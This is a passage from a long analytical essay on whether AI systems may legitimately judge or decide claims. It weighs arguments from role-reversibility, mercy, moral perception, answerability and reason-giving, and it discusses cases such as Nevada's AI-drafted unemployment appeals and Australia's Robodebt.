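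However, people can feel the gravity of judging without picturing themselves in the defendant's place. According to Cobb County Courier's *AI is showing up in court cases*, the legal scholar James Q. Whitman traces the standard of reasonable doubt to medieval Christian jurors, who were afraid to judge and punish because they believed those tasks belonged to God.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson say that the legal system will be ready for robot judges and jurors when it has robot defendants. This claim, offered partly for science fiction enthusiasts, follows from their view because a machine that could be a defendant would have something at stake. Frank Pasquale, who reviewed the article for Jotwell in 2019, doubts that a robot could ever be a defendant in the full sense. Its makers could program it to look remorseful on the way to jail, but it would not feel dismay at losing its liberty or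 assets. Giving AI agents legal duties by statute, as O'Keefe proposes, would create robot defendants in name without meeting Pasquale's objection.

Even a robot that could suffer might be fit to judge only other robots. If six months in storage meant little to it, while a woman would lose her job and her flat during six months in prison, the two would not face the same judgment in any sense that should reassure her.

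### Whether software could show mercy

In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023), Henderson and Brennan-Marquez add an argument about mercy, which they place in a tradition running from Anaximander through Aristotle to Seneca. They argue that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, that a humane legal system depends on mercy, and that mercy cannot be automated even in principle.

A judge can show mercy without being at risk of judgment, though thinking "that could have been me" may make the judge readier to spare someone. Seneca wrote his essay on mercy for the emperor Nero, who was less likely than anyone in Rome to stand trial, and presidents and governors still pardon people who have far less power than they do. Seneca does remind his reader that everyone has done wrong, which is closer to what Henderson and Brennan-Marquez need, but an emperor can recognize this without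 being at risk of judgment himself.

UConn Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of a later lecture by Brennan-Marquez, explains why mercy might resist automation. Justice concerns what people deserve, whereas mercy is undeserved and legal rules cannot fully explain it. If programmers told a sentencing system to take a year off the sentence of anyone caring for a sick parent, every carer would be entitled to the reduction, and granting it would be justice rather than mercy. If the system took a year off at random, it would be running a lottery, which is not mercy either.

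This is a good argument against systems that follow fixed rules or draw lots, but a language model could read a defendant's letter and recommend leniency for reasons that no programmer had listed. If mercy requires fellow feeling, today's software probably cannot show it. *The Morality of Mercy* instead describes mercy as suspending a wrongdoer's just punishment. On that definition, the judge only needs the power to waive what the law allows her to impose, and a legislature could give software the same power. The lecture summary's claim that mercy is "far harder to automate" than justice is more modest and more plausible than the claim that it is impossible to automate.

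Legal theorists also disagree about whether courts should show mercy. *The Morality of Mercy* explains that if a person should be punished if and only if he deserves it, then nobody can suspend a deserved punishment without contradiction. *Mercy in Context* lists other critics, along with defenders such as Martha Nussbaum and Antony Duff. Dan Markel, one of the critics, argues that mercy undermines a norm of reciprocity and fair dealing for both the victim and the offender. His argument is awkward for Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, who defend mercy by appealing to a different kind of reciprocity.

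Mercy has a smaller role outside criminal law. A benefits official has no power to grant money out of mercy to someone who does not qualify. She can interpret the criteria generously, but fairness to the applicant is already a reason to do that.

### Ebrahimi Afrouzi's reply

The legal philosopher Amin Ebrahimi Afrouzi replied in the same journal with *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* (2023). He accepts that role-reversibility is an ideal of democratic government, and that democracy needs it as long as humans do the judging. But he calls it a formal ideal that serves substantive ends. AI judges might achieve those ends without role-reversibility, in which case democracy might not need it once they had replaced human judges. More generally, he argues that a new technology can separate formal and substantive ideals that often go together, so anyone who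 assesses a disruptive technology has to examine each on its own.

When two children share a cake, a sensible rule is that one cuts and the other chooses. The rule gives the cutter a reason to cut evenly, since she will get the smaller piece if she doesn't. If a parent who doesn't want any cake cuts it, the children can drop the rule without making the division less fair.

One purpose of role-reversibility is restraint. In the classical version, which *Rule by Automation* (Sparks and Jayaram 2022) traces to Aristotle, rulers who are subject to their own decisions have a reason not to make them harsh. Software has no desire to be harsh, although the government that buys it may want harsh decisions. The buyers can also test software on thousands of old cases before using it to sentence anyone, which nobody can do with a newly appointed judge. If the aim is restraint, testing might achieve it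 better than making decision-makers subject to their own decisions.

Self-rule does not fit the pattern so neatly, because changing places is part of what Brennan-Marquez and Henderson mean by it. If a parliament adopted a sentencing system after a long public debate, published its criteria and kept the power to withdraw it, citizens could truthfully say that they had chosen to have their cases decided this way, but not that they decided the cases themselves. If Ebrahimi Afrouzi is right about the other ends, that difference is most of what remains of the original argument. The difference is real, just as members who run their own allotment society have something that customers of a well-managed commercial one lack, even if the vegetables are the same. But it seems too slight to justify many wrongful convictions, and it matters more in a jury trial than in an office where salaried staff decide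 parking appeals.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi's reply blocks an inference, but somebody would still have to show, for each end, that AI judges achieved it. In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, he himself opposes AI judges on the ground that their decisions would lack a normative rationale, a reason that bears on what someone ought to do. He imagines a "syntax monster" that studies statistical patterns in earlier texts and predicts, word for word, what a human judge would write. If Tom wants to know why he should pay Chris ten shillings, the monster can only cite patterns, which do not bear on whether Tom ought to pay. A judge who mechanically applies a rule does better, because a rule is the kind of thing that can justify a demand.

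He thinks that every AI system, present or future, resembles the monster, because all of them predict what humans would regard as correct. It is doubtful that all of them do. Developers also train systems by rewarding them for results, sometimes with no human answer to imitate. A system trained on legal rules might also apply them in whatever sense a tired magistrate does.

Juries are harder for him to account for because they give no reasons for their verdicts. He calls this objection powerful, sketches several answers and concedes that he may have to restrict his case to trials without juries. His argument therefore covers juries least well, although they best illustrate role-reversibility. Someone persuaded by both arguments could keep human jurors because of role-reversibility and human judges because of his argument.

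### Judges who could never face the charge

Under English law only a mother can commit infanticide, so a male judge who tries the charge could never face it himself. Sparks and Jayaram argue more generally that judges and administrators often hold office for long periods and make decisions about people much less fortunate or well connected than themselves. If role reversal has to be a realistic prospect, much of the law that humans administer is as objectionable as the automated kind. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could accept this as a criticism of existing courts, since on their view role-reversibility comes in degrees. They could also describe the charge more broadly, since a male judge could face a charge of killing someone.

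Broader descriptions do not help with corporate defendants. A company can pay a fine or lose its licence, but it cannot sit on a jury, and no juror will ever become a company. If robots may judge only robots, one might expect that only companies may judge companies, which nobody wants. Treating the shareholders and employees as the real defendants, since they could all serve as jurors, does not solve the problem, because a pensioner whose savings shrink slightly when a court fines a supermarket chain has not been on trial. It is more natural to say that role-reversibility protects human beings and gives little reason to object if software fines the supermarket for mislabelling meat.

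Children can change places with their judges only over a lifetime. In England a child can face criminal charges at ten but cannot serve on a jury until eighteen. The adults who try him were once ten, and he may be a juror at thirty, which is close to Aristotle's idea of ruling and being ruled in turn. In a dispute over where a child should live, however, having been a child may help the judge to understand but cannot restrain her, since no court will ever again decide which parent she lives with. A child with a severe intellectual disability, like some disability applicants, may never be able to judge anyone, even though his judge can still be exposed to judgment.

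It then matters what the judge must be exposed to. Pasquale says that anyone who dispenses justice must be eligible to be subject to the laws they apply. This requirement is too weak, because a judge can be subject to a law without being likely to suffer under it. Anatole France joked that the law forbids rich and poor alike to sleep under bridges, and a judge with two houses is subject to that law. Software could also meet the requirement if a legislature passed a statute making it subject to the same law.

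Requiring judges to be as likely to be judged as the people before them would be far too strong, because it would disqualify almost every professional judge and many jurors. In the United States, federal courts and most states exclude many people with felony convictions from juries, so those with the most experience of being judged are often barred from serving.

A better test is whether the judge could be put through the same procedure and suffer what it can impose. Until 1948, a British peer charged with a felony was tried in the House of Lords, while everyone else went before an ordinary jury. A lord who sat as a magistrate was bound by the same criminal law as the poacher in front of him, but would never have had to face the same court. Pasquale's review quotes Brennan-Marquez and Henderson as saying that those who judge should be vulnerable to the "processes and effects" of judgment,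 which fits this test. Male judges pass it in infanticide cases, because they would stand trial for homicide in the same courts. Software fails it as long as it cannot suffer a penalty.

This reading also deals with a counterexample from Sparks and Jayaram, who imagine a society that picks young people at random to rule for life, with wide discretion in interpreting the law. Anyone might have been picked, yet the rulers' decisions hardly look democratic. If the rulers could never stand trial themselves, they would fail the procedural test, however fair the lottery was. If they could stand trial, the arrangement would still be undemocratic, but for the familiar reason that nobody could vote them out.

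### Freedom from official discretion

Sparks and Jayaram think that the human judge, whom Brennan-Marquez and Henderson treat as a safeguard, is often the danger. They argue that "rule by automation" can make people freer and more equal. They use the phrase for any system that replaces human discretion in administering, enforcing or adjudicating the law, from red-light cameras to bail algorithms.

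Sparks and Jayaram take their idea of freedom from the philosopher Philip Pettit, for whom a person is unfree if someone else can interfere in her choices at will, even if he never does. The standard example is a slave with a kind master. Laws limit officials' power, but officials regain some of it through their discretion in applying the laws. A police officer who may search people on "reasonable suspicion", for example, has a good deal of say over who is searched. Pettit accepts such discretion under certain conditions, including that people can contest the decisions and have good grounds to trust whoever makes them. Sparks and Jayaram reply that the authorities will often defer to the police anyway, and that trust in officials is hard to secure. Software has no will, so people don't depend on its mood or have to flatter it.

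The argument from equality is similar. An official who twists the law to suit himself claims a higher standing than the citizens he deals with. Software may misinterpret the law, but it cannot do so in bad faith. Sparks and Jayaram compare the software with inherited laws, which some egalitarians welcome because the dead cannot be anyone's social superiors.

They accept that software can be a tool of the people who install it. A bank's lending algorithm merely carries out the bankers' will if customers have no influence over it and cannot contest its decisions. A public system could do better if elected representatives adopted it, people could challenge its results, and it considered only factors that everyone could accept.

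Their case is more convincing for simple rules than for machine learning. A red-light camera removes a traffic officer's discretion. But a model that has learned from old files what counts as "substantial help with daily life" does not apply a rule that anyone laid down in advance. *How AI-Adjudication Disrupts Law's Ability to Facilitate Moral Perceptual Progress* (van Grunsven, 2026) quotes the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt, who writes that such systems contain a new type of discretion. Engineers whom the applicant never meets exercise it when they design and train the model.

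Sparks and Jayaram also admit to unease about a machine sending someone to prison, even if the sentence is just. They suggest that it comes from losing another kind of reversal, which they call moral-evaluative. A defendant can evaluate the judge in return by blaming or resenting her, and she can feel it. In a caste system, by contrast, the lower castes may not properly blame the higher ones. People can criticise software but cannot sensibly resent it, and its designers can often say that they did not foresee what it would do. Sparks and Jayaram are not sure how much this matters, since marriage may need mutual resentment in a way that society does not.

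This kind of reversal handles the hard cases better than exposure to the same charge does, because a mother can resent a male judge and a teenager can resent an adult one. But it is hard to reconcile with the rest of Sparks and Jayaram's argument. They say themselves that a clerk who was only following rules is not a proper target for blame. People can therefore blame an official only to the extent that she had discretion, which automation is meant to remove. Anyone who values both freedom from officials and the ability to blame them has to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

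That choice would be different if machines were more capable. Sparks and Jayaram set aside advanced AI with something equivalent to a will because it is remote from their concerns, but Ebrahimi Afrouzi notes that the 2019 article imagines the future AI judge as a general intelligence. If such a machine had a will, people might reasonably resent it, but it could also dominate them, so the argument from freedom would no longer favour it over a human.

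### Moral perception

Van Grunsven's case for human judges rests on a judge's ability to be affected by the person in front of her. Van Grunsven uses "moral perception" to mean seeing other people as having rich inner lives that matter. It can be effortless, as when a parent notices a child shivering and fetches a coat, but people also fail at it constantly. For example, non-autistic people have long misread the gestures of autistic people as meaningless, though a parent can gradually learn to see more in them. Following the philosopher Iris Murdoch, van Grunsven treats moral perception as a skill that people can improve through effort.

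On this account, law at its best helps them to improve. The modern rule of law developed partly out of revulsion at judicial torture, and the Americans with Disabilities Act brought disabled people into workplaces where others had to deal with them as colleagues. In court, meeting a particular defendant can lead a judge to see that a general category does not fit. Van Grunsven thinks that software cannot be affected by anyone and that, because it relies on quantifiable data, it threatens to reduce people to what it can measure. It would also tend to carry past rulings forward, whereas human judges mature, and younger ones with different views eventually replace them.

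None of this requires the judge and the judged to be able to change places. A male judge may perceive the inner life of a mother charged with infanticide very clearly, and a judge may perceive a child's even if the child could not judge in return. A company has no inner life to perceive, which again suggests that human judges matter less in corporate cases.

The argument depends, however, on a contested theory of mind called enactivism, which holds that only living beings to whom things matter can make sense of the world. Van Grunsven acknowledges that the argument fails if perception is a separate module that supplies neutral information. Human judges have also often perceived badly. In the ten years after the disabilities act took effect, employers won 92 per cent of court cases. That figure does not show how many of the claims had merit, but van Grunsven accepts that judges' perceptions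 can undo what a statute achieves, and tentatively suggests using software to challenge judges by pointing out their likely blind spots.

The argument would also count against many decisions that humans already make. An official who refuses a disability benefit from the paperwork alone has never watched the applicant try to cook or get dressed. An official who reads only the applicant's scores cannot be affected by her. One who reads her doctors' letters might be, and one who visits her at home is more likely to be.

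## The argument that officials must answer to the people they decide about

An official who refuses a claim from the paperwork alone can still tell the applicant why, and the applicant can challenge those reasons. Several legal writers think that people lose this exchange when software decides. They use "reciprocity" to mean that the decision-maker is answerable to the person affected. The two need not be able to change places, so a male judge can answer to a mother and an adult to a child.

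### Fuller's bargain between government and citizen

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller gave the idea its best-known form in *The Morality of Law* (1964). He thought that a government that publishes rules in effect promises to judge people by those rules and no others, and that this promise gives people reason to obey. Officials who apply different rules break the promise. *Preserving the rule of law in the era of artificial intelligence (AI)* (Greenstein, 2021) likewise describes the rule of law as reciprocity between those who govern and those they govern.

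Fuller set eight requirements. There must be general rules, and officials must publish them. The rules must apply to the future, be understandable, not contradict one another, require only what people can do, and not change constantly. Officials must also follow the rules they have declared, which Fuller called congruence.

Seven of these requirements concern the rules themselves, and software can apply rules that meet them. A program that pays a pension to everyone over 66 applies a rule that anybody can read. Machine learning makes these requirements harder to meet. It may be impossible to write down a trained model's standard in a form applicants could follow, and the standard may change whenever engineers retrain the model.

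Congruence requires officials to apply the law as declared, and both people and machines have poor records of doing so. The legal philosopher John Tasioulas, in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, cites a study of American asylum applications that were randomly assigned to judges. One judge admitted 5 per cent of applicants and another 88 per cent. Unless asylum law is vague enough to permit both rates, at least one of the judges was not applying it. Australia's Robodebt programme automatically clawed back welfare payments on the false assumption that people earned the same amount in every reporting period. Lord Sales, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, said in his 2025 lecture *The application of public law values and principles in automated governance* that the government later refunded 740 million Australian dollars to more than 381,000 people.

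Software can also follow Fuller's bargain exactly and still produce an unlawful result. Sales describes a case about Universal Credit, a British benefit that falls as a claimant's monthly earnings rise. The regulations counted the pay received in each assessment month, because that was easy to automate. When a payday fell on a weekend or bank holiday, some claimants received two salaries in one assessment month and lost much of their benefit. The Court of Appeal held in 2020 that the scheme was irrational. A clerk applying the same regulations would have reached the same figure, so these claimants needed a better rule more than a human decision-maker.

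Congruence is therefore the only one of Fuller's requirements that might call for a human decision-maker, and it does so only if it covers how officials reach their decisions as well as what they decide. Tasioulas argues that it covers both.

### Tasioulas on output and process

Tasioulas asks whether AI should replace appellate judges rather than assist them. He tests the proposal against Fuller's formal conception of the rule of law because he thinks AI has the best chance of meeting that standard. Software doesn't get tired or take bribes, and it can treat like cases alike.

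Tasioulas's main opponent is the legal scholar Eugene Volokh, who would accept AI judges if their opinions persuaded a panel of expert lawyers at least as well as human judges' opinions do. For Volokh, "what matters is the result, not the process". Tasioulas replies that people often have reasons to care about both. For example, someone choosing a husband has reason to make the choice herself, even if her parents or a government data analyst would choose better.

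Tasioulas thinks process matters in law because of rational autonomy, which is people's ability to step back from their desires, weigh the reasons for and against an action, and act on their own judgment. Clear and stable rules respect this ability by letting people plan. Officials respect it fully only when they reach a decision because the law requires it, not when their decision just happens to agree with the law. He derives three values from this, which he calls explainability, answerability and reciprocity.

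He has four worries about explainability. An explanation of a machine's decision may be secret or may not exist. It may be too technical for an ordinary citizen. It may describe a statistical pattern when the citizen needs a justification. Or it may justify the decision without having helped produce it. He illustrates the third worry with Lex Machina, a system that apparently predicts the outcomes of American patent cases better than patent lawyers do, using facts such as the names of the judge and the law firms. A court that decided cases this way might often be right, but it would not be applying patent law.

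Answerability depends on commitment. A judge commits herself to following the law, to making her decisions match it, and to the view that the law requires this particular decision. She could have withheld each of these commitments, so the losing party can hold her to them. Tasioulas thinks that litigants value this even when they strongly disagree with the result. He cites the psychologist Mandeep Dhami, who found that offenders she worked with preferred a human judge to an algorithm even knowing that the human might make more errors. Dhami herself prefers the algorithm. The offenders' preference shows that people care about who judges them, but it doesn't show what they value about a human judge.

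Tasioulas uses "reciprocity" to mean that officials and citizens recognise each other as people who can act on reasons, and that both reason from the same law, citizens to plan and officials to decide. In a trial, the parties argue their case, and the judge's reasons show that she has considered their arguments. Reciprocity in this sense requires less than Brand's shared authority, because neither party has to be mortal or able to make the other's claim. Tasioulas says that current AI, and even the general intelligence some researchers expect, cannot step back from its goals and commit itself to the law. If a later system could, his argument would no longer exclude it, but Brand's still would.

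An applicant with advanced dementia cannot take part in this kind of reciprocity, because she cannot plan around the rules or follow a judge's reasons. Answerability suits her case better, because the official can give the reasons to her daughter or to a tribunal, and either can object on her behalf.

Tasioulas allows that AI might sometimes replace judges and sometimes work with them. He accepts that a country has to weigh the three values against gains in consistency, speed and cost, and that the balance will vary with the area of law, the resources available and the local institutions. He sees no reason to expect either wholesale adoption or wholesale rejection. But he argues that the case for AI judges has serious limits, even on the value that favours it most.

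He also considers the objection that he compares real machines with ideal judges, when real judges often rationalise decisions they reached for other reasons. He answers that human judges could at least do better, which gives people something to hope for. That is a fair defence of a court that sometimes lives up to the ideal, but it offers little to an applicant whose benefits office has sent everyone the same three standard paragraphs for ten years.

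### A judge's commentary

In *Commentary on John Tasioulas*, Justice Kristina Stern of the Court of Appeal of New South Wales largely agrees with Tasioulas. She says his analysis reinforces what many judges already feel about their work, but she raises two difficulties.

One is the jury, whose unexplained verdicts are also a problem for Ebrahimi Afrouzi. If the public accepts unexplained verdicts from twelve people, the trouble with machines may be something other than a lack of explanation. Stern suggests that it may be the absence of a "human and moral framework". She does not say what this framework consists of, but the arguments about changing places and moral perception seem the most natural way to fill it in. Tasioulas himself praises the jury for letting ordinary citizens share in judging. He can do so consistently only if reciprocity sometimes makes up for a lack of stated reasons.

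The other difficulty is that judges' published reasons may hide their real ones where the government puts pressure on them or they decide out of party loyalty. Stern thinks AI might then have advantages that it lacks in a country with independent courts. She adds that a government could also influence the software, and that judges are unlikely to understand how it works.

She also warns of "technology creep". Courts readily accept tools that only support a judge, but these tools can shape the outcome even though the judge officially makes the decision. In Brazil, a system called VICTOR helps to filter appeals to the Supreme Federal Court. In China, courts have reportedly used a platform called Phoenix in more than 15,000 cases, and its tasks include drafting a judgment for the judge to review and sign.

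### Whether a machine that writes good reasons has given reasons

Suppose software refuses the disability applicant and writes her a letter. The letter cites the right section of the statute, discusses both doctors' reports and explains why her difficulties with cooking fall short of "substantial help with daily life". She can check the letter against the law and use it to prepare an appeal just as well as if a person had written it.

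Volokh asks an AI judge only to give reasons that support its decision, not to explain how it reached that decision. Tasioulas calls such reasons "a fool's gold version" of the real thing if they did not cause the decision. His criticism is strongest when one program makes the decision and a separate one writes the justification.

It is weaker against a language model that gives its reasons before its result, because what the model has already written can affect what it writes next. Officials can partly test whether it did by removing one doctor's report and running the case again to see whether the result changes. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2022) recommends such comparisons, for example changing only an applicant's race to see whether the system treats like cases alike. Nobody can run the same test on a judge, who would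 remember the first version of the case. It may therefore be easier to find out what caused a machine's decision than what caused a person's.

These tests are imperfect. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025) point out in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* that an explanation that holds for one case may not hold for the next, and that several contradictory explanations can fit the same model. They therefore ask how faithful an explanation must be to what the system did. The answer depends on why people should be able to contest decisions. EU legislation grants some rights to an explanation but does not settle how faithful it must be.

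If contestation exists to correct mistakes, a merely plausible explanation is nearly useless, because the applicant will attack a reason that had no effect on the decision. Metikoš and van Domselaar find this purpose both in economic theories, which weigh the cost of errors against the cost of procedures, and in Ronald Dworkin's theory that people have a moral right to the correct decision. If the purpose is instead to respect people as rational agents, they think a plausible explanation may be enough, since human judges do not reveal their inner motives either and litigants respond to the written reasons.

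On this last point Tasioulas has the better view, although he too starts from respect for rational agents. Giving an applicant a plausible but fictional explanation to argue with hardly respects her reason. Metikoš and van Domselaar also conclude that plausibility is not enough. They favour a theory that treats litigants as social equals, many of whom have little money, time or technical knowledge. Such people need an understandable and faithful explanation of their own case, even if courts must sometimes use a simpler and less accurate model to provide it. Otherwise, explanations could become "procedural sedatives", which leave people feeling fairly treated while the errors continue.

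Even a faithful explanation may have nobody who is answerable for it. When an official tells an applicant that she does not qualify because she can cook a simple meal, the official commits to that reason, and must defend it or give it up if the applicant shows that the statute does not mention cooking. A language model can also revise its letter, but nobody can reproach it for carelessness. The model can therefore produce reasons, but the agency has given them to the applicant only if somebody there has adopted them.

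### Nevada's unemployment appeals

Nevada's employment department has built a system that depends on that act of adoption. A worker who disputes a decision on unemployment benefits gets a hearing before a state employee called an appeals referee. Hearings take place by video, and software transcribes them, according to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025). A Google system then compares the transcript with the law and with earlier cases and recommends a decision. The system writes its answer using material it looks up in a database of Nevada unemployment law and past appeals, according to Gizmodo's *Google's AI will help decide whether unemployed workers get benefits*. The department did not train a new model for this.

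Arab Times' *Nevada to use AI for unemployment appeals, some lawmakers skeptical* (2026) reported that the department was preparing to start using the tool in March 2026. Under the plan, the AI writes the ruling, and a referee must approve it before it takes effect. The department's director, Christopher Sewell, calls the AI a tool and says humans must review everything.

The time savings are smaller than they first appear. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reports that the software needs about five minutes to produce a ruling, and that the referee's review may add 10 to 30 minutes. Without AI, a ruling takes from ten minutes to several hours. A difficult case would therefore go much faster with AI, but a ten-minute case would take longer unless the referee skimped on the review.

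The contract requires the system to be right in 90 per cent of cases, as judged by state workers, though the department wants a somewhat higher rate. At that rate, a thousand appeals would produce a hundred wrong drafts for referees to catch. In tests on old appeals, the system sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and missed information in the documents. Sewell says the department has fixed both problems. Missed information is the more worrying problem for answerability, because a ruling that overlooks a document can still seem sound.

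In *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion article in The Nevada Independent, human resources consultant Bryan Driscoll says that the department has introduced the tool, nobody can opt out, and it is unclear whether the department will tell claimants about it. A claimant who doesn't know that software drafted her ruling cannot ask the referee whether the reasons are the referee's own.

Frank Pasquale (2025), in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?*, reports that under the plan, a referee who agrees with the draft signs it, while one who disagrees revises it and the department investigates the discrepancy. This is a sensible way to improve the software, but it makes agreeing with the draft easier than disagreeing. Pasquale also relays a warning that Nevada's district courts cannot replace a referee's judgment with their own. If a referee signs a draft with factual errors, a court may be unable to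 correct them.

### Whether officials may delegate the reasoning

Pasquale argues that in many cases a human must work out the reasons for a decision, not merely approve them. Judges have always had clerks to write drafts, but he thinks clerks differ from generative AI because a clerk reasons about a world she has some experience of, while generative AI, like Ebrahimi Afrouzi's syntax monster, only predicts the next piece of text. He also thinks, much as Susienka does, that a system without felt experience cannot really engage with someone's case.

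This part of Pasquale's argument is not very strong. How a model produces a sentence does not show whether the sentence is a good legal reason, and a clerk fresh from law school may also know nothing about unemployment. His other argument does not depend on how capable the software is. Some laws require the decision-maker to consider a case personally, and under those laws even an excellent summary by a human is not enough.

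His example is *Tickner v Chapman*, an Australian case about a proposed bridge and land that First Nations women regarded as sacred. A statute required the minister to consider people's representations, but he relied on a summary for some of them. Justice Burchett held that the minister had to "apply his own mind" to the issues. Assistants could help him find out what the documents contained, but he could not rely on their assessment of the documents' worth. Justice Kiefel added that a minister who reads only a summary considers "someone else's view" of the representations.

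By that standard, a Nevada referee could use software to find the relevant part of a two-hour hearing, but could not let it decide which witness to believe. If she held the hearing and also signs the ruling, she can compare the draft ruling with what she remembers of the witnesses. She might then fully adopt its reasons as her own, as a judge may adopt a clerk's draft. This would be much harder for a referee who had only the transcript and the draft.

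*Tickner* does not bind anyone in Nevada, and the ruling rested on a particular statute. Pasquale acknowledges that American courts in similar cases look for a satisfactory explanation more than for personal consideration. Under a related doctrine, British and Australian courts can overturn a decision if an official relied on technology instead of using her own discretion, but this doctrine does not exist in the United States. Pasquale wants courts to strengthen such doctrines, so his argument is partly a proposal for new law.

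Pasquale also accepts that rubber-stamping is older than AI and hard to prove. The legal scholar Adam Samaha has considered "thoughtfulness audits" of officials but has reservations about their cost and about how to verify the results. Pasquale does not want a human to reason through every decision. He would let software issue a ticket when a video shows a driver passing a red light, or handle an online application for a fishing licence, provided that people can appeal to a person reasonably soon and nearby. He thinks that cases this simple and minor are relatively rare in administration.

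### Answering for a machine as a minister answers for a department

British ministers answer to Parliament for many decisions they have never seen. Few people think a pension decision is illegitimate because the minister knows nothing about it. If a minister can answer for thousands of civil servants, it seems she could answer for software too, since people in her department chose it, tested it and decided where to use it.

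Tasioulas calls this a vitally important point and accepts that humans remain responsible, but he thinks a valuable kind of responsibility disappears. The people who introduce a system answer for it to everyone it affects, as a group, while a judge answers to each person for the decision in that person's case. If the disability applicant asks why she was refused and the minister replies that the software performed well on 50,000 old claims, the minister has not explained why her claim was refused.

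The history of English public law supports this reply. Sales explains that the law developed without treating the state as a single legal actor. Courts supervised individual officials, who had to explain their decisions. So in addition to a minister's general answer to Parliament, an official can give a more specific answer in court. If software replaces the official, the minister can still give the general answer, but there may be nobody to give the specific one.

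Sales himself does not conclude that a human must decide. He sees automation as partly an extension of the growth of bureaucracy, to which the courts have already adapted, and says that values such as accountability and dignity remain central whether humans or machines make the decisions. His worry is the practical one that an authority with an opaque system may be unable to comply with its duty of candour, which requires public authorities to give the court all relevant material explaining how they reached a decision.

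One of his cases shows that courts can make an institution answer for its software. Mr Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition in public places. The Court of Appeal found that officers had too much discretion over whom to look for and where, and that the force had breached its equality duty by failing to satisfy itself that the software was free of unacceptable racial bias. The police had to answer for how they used the system and what they had failed to check, but nobody had to explain why the software matched or failed to match a particular face.

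Lazar thinks that answers about a whole system are often the right kind. He argues that officials owe explanations primarily to the political community that authorises them to use power, and only secondarily to the person they decide about. Citizens must be able to tell whether officials have the right to use power and are using it properly. He imagines a town that secretly appoints a thousand litter constables and keeps no record of their names. He concludes that the town has failed to give the constables authority, because none of them can prove that they have it.

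A department could meet Lazar's demand without involving a human in every case. It would have to show which rules and evidence its system uses, whether small changes in the input alter the result, which people made the choices behind the system, and how their authority traces back to the public. Citizens need to know how the department reached its decision and who was entitled to make it, as well as why the outcome is justified. Human officials can meet the same demand by describing their procedures and evidence, so it matters little that their private motives are obscure.

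This is a good account of what a government owes its citizens, but it does little for the applicant, who has in mind a duty owed to her in particular. She could not tell from a report showing that the system works well whether it had read her second doctor's letter. Lazar allows for her complaint, since he thinks people may have due process rights of their own, but his argument does not explain those rights.

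Tasioulas's reply is harder to sustain in ordinary offices. The official who refused an application may have retired by the time the applicant appeals, so a colleague who has never seen the file has to defend the refusal. The applicant may still get a proper answer if the colleague reads the file, gives her own view of it and is free to admit that the refusal was wrong. The colleague could do the same if software had refused the application. An institution can therefore have a person answer to the applicant after the decision, even if software made it.

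But it would provide this only to people who appeal. If an applicant is too ill to fight the software's refusal, no one ever takes responsibility for the decision, whereas a human official would at least have signed it. How much the signature matters depends on what the official did beforehand. If the official read the letters and thought about them, the applicant received some of what Tasioulas values without asking for it.

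## Which decisions would require a human

Brand's broadest view is that a human should decide wherever one party has a duty and another has the matching claim. Taken literally, this covers far more than decisions about benefits, loans and prison terms. People also have claims not to be deceived, injured or discriminated against, and much ordinary software affects whether others respect those claims.

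### The claim-right trigger taken literally

A spam filter should stop fake invoices and let through letters from a solicitor. If it makes a mistake, the user may lose money or miss a deadline. She has a claim against whoever sent the fake invoice, and probably a claim to reasonable care from her email provider. But if a human had to decide about each message, a stranger would have to read all her email, and she also has a claim against that intrusion.

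A pedestrian has a claim that drivers not run her over. A car's emergency braking system may have less than a second to stop the car, so no human could approve its decision in time. Requiring a human decision would make the car more likely to hit her.

Brand and Nannini take the term "implicit ethical agency" from the philosopher James Moor and use it for AI that functions on its own as a human would in a particular moral situation. Limiting the requirement to such systems would not narrow it much, because it would still cover the braking system, which does what an alert driver would do, and the spam filter, which does what a secretary used to do.

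If the requirement also covered moral claims, a human would have to make even more decisions. Suppose a man lets his calendar app decline any invitation that clashes with work, and it cancels a lunch he had promised a friend. The friend had a moral claim to his company, so the requirement would apply to the cancellation, though nobody wants a responsible AI framework to cover such cases.

### Four ways to limit it

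An institution could limit the requirement for a human to decisions that determine a claim, to adverse decisions, to decisions that need discretion, or to decisions by public bodies. The table applies each limit to four cases. In the first, a roadside camera records a speeding car and software issues the fine that the law fixes for that speed. In the others, a pension agency's software starts paying a woman when she turns 66, an emergency department's system ranks patients by urgency, and a bank's model refuses someone a personal loan.

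| A human is necessary only for | Speeding fine | Automatic pension | Emergency triage | Refusal of a loan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decisions that determine a claim | Yes | Yes | Disputable | Usually no |
| Adverse decisions | Yes | No | Yes, for patients who must wait | Yes |
| Decisions that need discretion | No | No | Yes | Yes, unless the bank uses fixed criteria |
| Decisions by public bodies | Yes | Yes | Depends on who runs the hospital | No |

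If the requirement applied only to decisions that determine a claim, it would not cover the spam filter or the brakes. A car that brakes too late may injure a pedestrian, but its software does not determine what anyone owes her. The requirement would still cover the fine, which puts the driver in debt to the state, and the pension decision, which gives the woman a claim to monthly payments.

The loan is a harder case. A bank is generally free to refuse one, so a refusal doesn't change the borrower's legal position. It may breach her claim not to be discriminated against, but the brakes may breach a claim too, so a possible breach doesn't distinguish the two cases. This limit therefore excludes Brand and Nannini's own main example. They could reply that the borrower has a moral claim to a judgment on merit, but then everyone who applies for a job, tries to rent a flat or sends a poem to a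 magazine presumably has one too.

Institutions can also avoid this limit by describing a decision as a lesser step, such as sorting cases. *When is a decision automated?* recounts how the British Home Office defended its tool for sorting visa applications as "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". The Home Office promised to stop using the tool in August 2020, before a court could hear the case, so no judge ruled on that defence. A hospital could likewise say that its triage software only sets the order in which patients see a doctor, and that every patient will eventually be seen, although the order is most of what matters to a patient with a burst appendix.

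It can also be hard to say when anyone determined the claim. Raso (2024), in *Responsible AI*, points out that software, databases, officials, members of the public and institutions produce government decisions together, although people often describe an agency or an AI system as deciding on its own. An official may refuse a benefit because one program flagged the application and another generated the interpretation of the statute she relied on.

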